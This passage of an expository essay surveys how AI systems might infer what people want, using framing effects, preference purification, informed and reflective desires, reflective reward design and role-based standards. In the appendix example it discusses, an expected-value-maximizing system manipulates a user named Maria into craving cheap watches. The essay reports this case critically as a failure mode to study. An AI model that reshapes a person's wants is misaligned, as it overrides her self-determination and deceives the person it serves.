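| Do what he would want if he were fully informed | Whatever someone predicts an informed Tom would want |
| Do what he endorses on reflection | Whatever he decides after thinking it over, though thinking may change what he wants |
| Do what a good assistant would do | Perhaps keep the block, but let him lift it after a short wait |

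### Inconsistent choices with a consistent aim

People can be inconsistent for good reasons, so inconsistency isn't always a sign of error. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who takes an apple when the fruit basket holds two but takes nothing when it holds only one, because she doesn't want to be the person who took the last apple. Under a standard condition in economics, someone who picks an option from a longer menu should also pick it from a shorter menu that includes it. The guest breaks this condition even though her aim, to have an apple if she can take one politely, never changes.

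People can also learn from the options on a menu. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would leave if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. She likes tea as much as before, but she has learned something about her host.

An observer can make the guest's choices consistent by describing her options more fully, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts. But this could make any behaviour look consistent. A shopper who always buys the rightmost stockings might want stockings from the right. To rule out such explanations, the observer has to decide which differences between situations could matter to the person choosing.

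Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call a feature of the situation a frame if it may affect what people choose but has no bearing on which option they prefer. The order of items on a screen is normally a frame. The season is not a frame for someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, because the weather is a good reason to switch.

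### Dropping suspect choices

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a cautious rule that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. The rule separates the things a person chooses between from the conditions in which she chooses, such as how a cafeteria displays its food. Under the rule, a planner should respect her choice between two things if the conditions don't affect it, and otherwise draw no conclusion about that pair.

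An experiment with coffee mugs, published by Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues in 1990, illustrates how much this leaves open. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and were then offered the same sums to give it back. Students in both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Suppose one student would give either figure, depending on whether she already had the mug. The rule implies that she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $8 to the mug, but it doesn't determine whether she would rather have the mug or $5.

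To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding suspect choices. A choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she intended. This rule works well for the annotator who misread 500 milligrams as 5,000.

It works less well when the supposed impairment might also give insight. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Discarding the afternoon choices because hunger distorts judgement could be a mistake. If the snack will arrive on a late afternoon, a hungry worker may have a better idea of how much she will enjoy it than someone who has just had lunch. Tom could make the same argument at eleven at night, when he can feel how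 much he wants to play.

### People whom the frame does not move

Goldin and Reck point out that researchers usually see each person choose only once, so the researchers can't tell whose choices would have changed. Goldin and Reck propose a method that works despite this limitation, at least for groups.

Suppose a company randomly makes either A or B the default. When A is the default, 80% of customers choose it, and when B is the default, 50% still choose A. Assume that a default never drives anyone away from it. Then the 50% who chose A against the default would have chosen A in any case. Similarly, the 20% who chose B when A was the default always choose B. The remaining 30% follow the default. The share of consistent choosers who prefer A is therefore

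0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71%

The choices don't show what the other 30% prefer. If they all prefer B, then 50% of all customers prefer A, and if they all prefer A, the figure is 80%. It is 71% only if the followers have the same preferences as everybody else.

Some people would include only the consistent choosers, because they think someone who follows the default has no preference worth counting. This can change the outcome of a vote. If A needs a two-thirds majority and half the voters see each version of the question, A loses with 65% of all votes but wins with 71% when only consistent voters are counted.

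The calculation also assumes that the default isn't itself a reason to choose an option and that people who choose the same thing under both defaults prefer it. The second assumption can easily fail. A worker might turn down a pension under either default because she gives too little weight to the future, and the method would count her as not wanting one. Similarly, a developer could show annotators two AI answers in both orders and keep only the annotators who pick the same answer each time. This would remove the effect of position, but not the effect of mistakenly believing that long answers are careful ones.

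Some customers may also be contrary and reject whatever the default is. Suppose 40% of customers always choose A, 10% always choose B, 40% follow the default and 10% reject it. The company would again see 80% and 50%, but now 80% of the consistent customers prefer A. If the company can't rule out contrary customers, it can conclude only that at least 71% of consistent customers prefer A, and that between 30% and 100% of all customers do.

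Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that changed its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and when the firm enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. If nobody was contrary, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted to join. Employees may have taken the default as advice from their employer, in which case it was not just a frame. But employees who were not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions towards the default rate, as they probably would have if they had seen it as a recommendation.

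The result for the whole workforce depends on what we assume about the employees who followed the default.

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who wanted to join | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They wanted the same as the consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They wanted the same as consistent employees of similar pay and age and the same sex and race | 71% | 75% |
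| Employees followed the default when they had little to gain by choosing for themselves | 56% | 69% |

The second row is doubtful because groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who wanted to join. Tom's case has a similar problem, since people who make the same request in the morning and at night may do so because the game doesn't tempt them. They are therefore a poor guide to what Tom wants.

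### Whether there is a rational chooser to recover

All these economists hope to infer undistorted preferences from distorted choices. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe distorted choices as those people would not make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman calls the attempt to remove the distortions "preference purification".

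Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. It assumes that the inner agent's preferences don't depend on context, but nobody has explained what reasoning would produce such preferences. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently, and they ask whether SuperReasoner would be too.

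He would certainly know more than Joe about what the cake might do to his health, and he could stick to a diet if he had decided on one. But intelligence and memory don't determine how much he wants a slice. Seeing the cake could make him want it without any error in his reasoning. Similarly, valuing the mug at $7 in one context and $3 in another seems odd, but we can't tell from the inconsistency alone which figure is the mistake.

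Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest one, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. Their choice can be checked against an objective ranking by price, but no such ranking exists for apples and Mars bars.

One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this view, we can ask what her preferences would be if they were coherent without supposing that some part of her already has them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but we need more than coherence to choose a value for the mug, because the student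 would be coherent whether she always valued it at $3 or always at $7.

Hausman treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. In *'On the Econ within'*, a response to him, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

Some decisions can't wait for this dispute to be settled. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about medical risks, but the answers were inconsistent. The researchers propose to estimate how far the patient misjudged probabilities and gave extra weight to losses, remove both effects, and choose the treatment that the corrected answers favour. This is sensible if the survey's wording caused the extra weight on losses, but if the patient truly dreads losing what health they have, the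 correction removes something they care about.

### What an informed person would want

Many philosophers have looked for a better standard in what a person would want under improved conditions. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want, and the answer is clear fluids. (The dispositional theories discussed earlier use similar conditions to define what is valuable for people in general.)

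Lonnie is an easy case because he wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. Information can also change what a person cares about. A medical student who watches fifty operations may lose her horror of blood, either because she has learned that there was nothing to fear or because she has just got used to it. If she has just got used to it, it is hard to see why her later reaction should override her earlier one.

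Other philosophers look to what a person endorses. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who feel the same craving. One wishes the craving did not move him, while the other is content with it. On Frankfurt's account, the first is not doing what he really wants when he takes the drug. If this is right, Tom's phone should check whether he is content to be someone who plays until two in the morning. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so Frankfurt needs to explain why it should outrank the others.

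Both standards have trouble if the result of reflection depends on the order in which a person hears the arguments. Suppose Nadia is considering a job abroad and places herself on a scale from −1 (stay) to 1 (go). She starts at 0, and whenever she hears a case for one side, she moves halfway towards that end. If she first hears the case for going, she moves to 0.5, and the case for staying then takes her to −0.25. In the reverse order, she moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. She hears the same arguments both times but reaches opposite conclusions. Continuing to alternate the arguments doesn't help, because she ends up at about 0.33 each time she hears the case for going and about −0.33 each time she hears the case for staying.

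A defender could say that Nadia reflects badly and that an ideal reasoner would weigh both cases together. That seems right, but someone then has to decide how much weight each case deserves for her, which her reflection was supposed to reveal.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that something as trivial as question order can change how people assess their own values. The evidence comes from a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, in which Americans were more willing to let Japan restrict American imports if an interviewer had first asked whether the United States should be able to restrict Japanese ones. Their answer after that question is arguably the better one, because the question reminded them to be fair. So not every order effect is a distortion, and we again need a view about what good reflection involves to tell which ones are.

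*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. Informed preferences work when someone is learning facts or discovering what she already likes. But people also drift, adapt to hardship, or deliberately take up a way of life in order to come to value it, and they may be no better informed afterwards. An assistant that serves only current preferences would have a reason to make them easier to satisfy, while one that also serves past and future preferences needs a way to weigh them against each other.

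### Reflection with a guide

An observer who wants to know what someone would endorse on reflection can also help them reflect. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people reflect through conversation. In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by respectful behaviour in a simple game, where four agents each own an orchard on a small grid and one of them earns a reward for every apple it picks.

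The system shows the user a few varied clips of this agent and asks whether it acted respectfully, and why. A language model guesses what the user's judgements depend on and suggests other things to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a simplified example. The system guesses that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then asks whether it also matters if the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. The user responds and may judge the clips again. The system then asks about the clip it is least sure of. Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and predicts how the user would judge new clips.

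In a second study, Blair and colleagues asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. In both studies, participants talked to the system and then labelled 50 scenarios themselves. The researchers compared the system's predictions with those of a similar system without the reflective exchange, and with those of small neural networks trained only on labels.

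| Method | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Same approach without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50%. The conversations yielded a lot from very little data, using only four examples in the first study and six in the second. People willing to label 30 car dilemmas would have done better with an ordinary network. The size of reflection's advantage in the second study is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 percentage points.

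The network trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than chance at predicting respect, probably because people meant different things by it. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each considered seven features.

Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. If the system persuades someone that picking up rubbish is respectful, it will predict her labels better because it helped to form them. The study cannot distinguish this from the conversation bringing out what she already thought.

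Researchers could test this by collecting some labels before the conversation and randomly giving people different suggestions. If people's definitions followed the suggestions they received, the results would depend on the path the conversation took, as Nadia's did. Even then, a participant might reasonably prefer her new definition. She had probably never thought about what respect means for an agent in an orchard, so she may have had little existing opinion for the system to distort.

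### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for a minimal set of normative assumptions from which an AI system could infer the rest. Armstrong proposed such a set in a 2019 research agenda. He starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make when they imagine two situations that differ in a few respects. Tom makes one when he pictures tomorrow's meeting with and without a night's sleep, and another when he pictures the next level of the game. Armstrong assumes that these comparisons count as real preferences, even if the person does not act on them.

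Armstrong would then combine the person's preferences into a single utility function, using her views about those preferences to weight each one. He calls this synthesis because he doesn't think people have a finished set of preferences to discover. To learn what someone thinks about situations she has never considered, he favours brief hypothetical questions, since a long series of them could lead her to almost any view.

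A possible objection to these assumptions is that imagined comparisons leave out what people know only through habit or feeling, such as how much salt a cook adds to her soup. The method also needs a way to identify the comparisons in a person's head, and different weightings of them would give different results. Armstrong accepts that no synthesis is uniquely correct and aims for an adequate one.

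A system that has almost the right account of someone's wants may still do harm if it can change them. Armstrong and Mindermann work through this in an appendix. Suppose Maria's life is worth 10 by her present wants. A system could manipulate her into craving cheap watches, which would lower that figure to 9, but the life would be worth 200 by the standard of the craving. The system is 99% sure that the craving would not be what she really wants. If it maximises expected value, it compares 10 with

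0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91

and manipulates her.

They propose to detect such cases by measuring how badly Maria's resulting behaviour would serve her original wants. But by this measure, a system also overrides her wants if it leaves her as imperfectly rational as it found her. The measure would even give the system a reason to take control of her choices to serve her wants better. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

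### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers should stop treating people's preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

One of their arguments is that annotators mostly aren't reporting their own wants. Developers ask them how helpful or truthful an answer is, and they judge how good it is as an answer of that kind, just as a judge at a dog show can rank the poodles without wanting to own one. If so, a rating counts when the annotator applied the standard correctly, whatever she would have liked for herself. This resembles the roles Coyne gives annotators of extending designers' judgement or supplying evidence.

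Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also imagine that developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and that most say yes. These answers may be excellent evidence of what users would enjoy, but they don't show that the model should write the stories. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, which a simple count of preferences would not give them.

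An assistant's role can also guide its behavior when a person has no preference to infer. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either option is better or that they are equally good. A method that fits a reward function would still assign each option a number. On this view, a good assistant would help her understand the choice and leave the decision to her.

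Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, illustrates the idea with hospitals. Nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and advocating for them, while doctors may concentrate on accurate diagnosis and treatment. If developers pooled ratings from both professions, they could lose the difference between two sets of standards that each make sense for their own profession.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the assistant still has to infer what people want once it starts work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it must learn what each user wants, and treat this as separate from learning how to help. Under the standard, Tom's phone might have to respect his considered wishes, but it would still need to work out whether he expresses them in the morning or at night. They also say that a good assistant lets people's values change in acceptable ways and does not manipulate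 people. To do this, it must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate change, and they admit that it is not obvious how.

A second reply is that agreement on a standard is itself a set of reactions. People may approve of a rule because they misunderstand it or because their friends support it, so votes on standards are hard to interpret for the same reasons ratings are. A supporter of agreed standards could answer that a rule people have accepted through a fair procedure has some authority even if we can't tell what each of them wanted. That is plausible for public rules, such as those on when a system should refuse a request, but less plausible for Tom's game, which hardly affects anyone else.

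Li warns that negotiation requires groups to spend time working out and communicating their values. Communities with fewer resources for this may get worse standards, which could deepen existing inequalities. Developers may also not know what they would be negotiating about. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

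Standards can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that training on preferences fixes the target at the time developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. A negotiated standard would have the same problem if nobody renegotiated it. Suppose the agreed rule is that a phone may lift a user's block after a ten-minute wait. If game designers then learn to keep people wanting to play throughout the wait, the rule will no longer protect Tom, and someone will have to decide whether his requests at ten past eleven still count.
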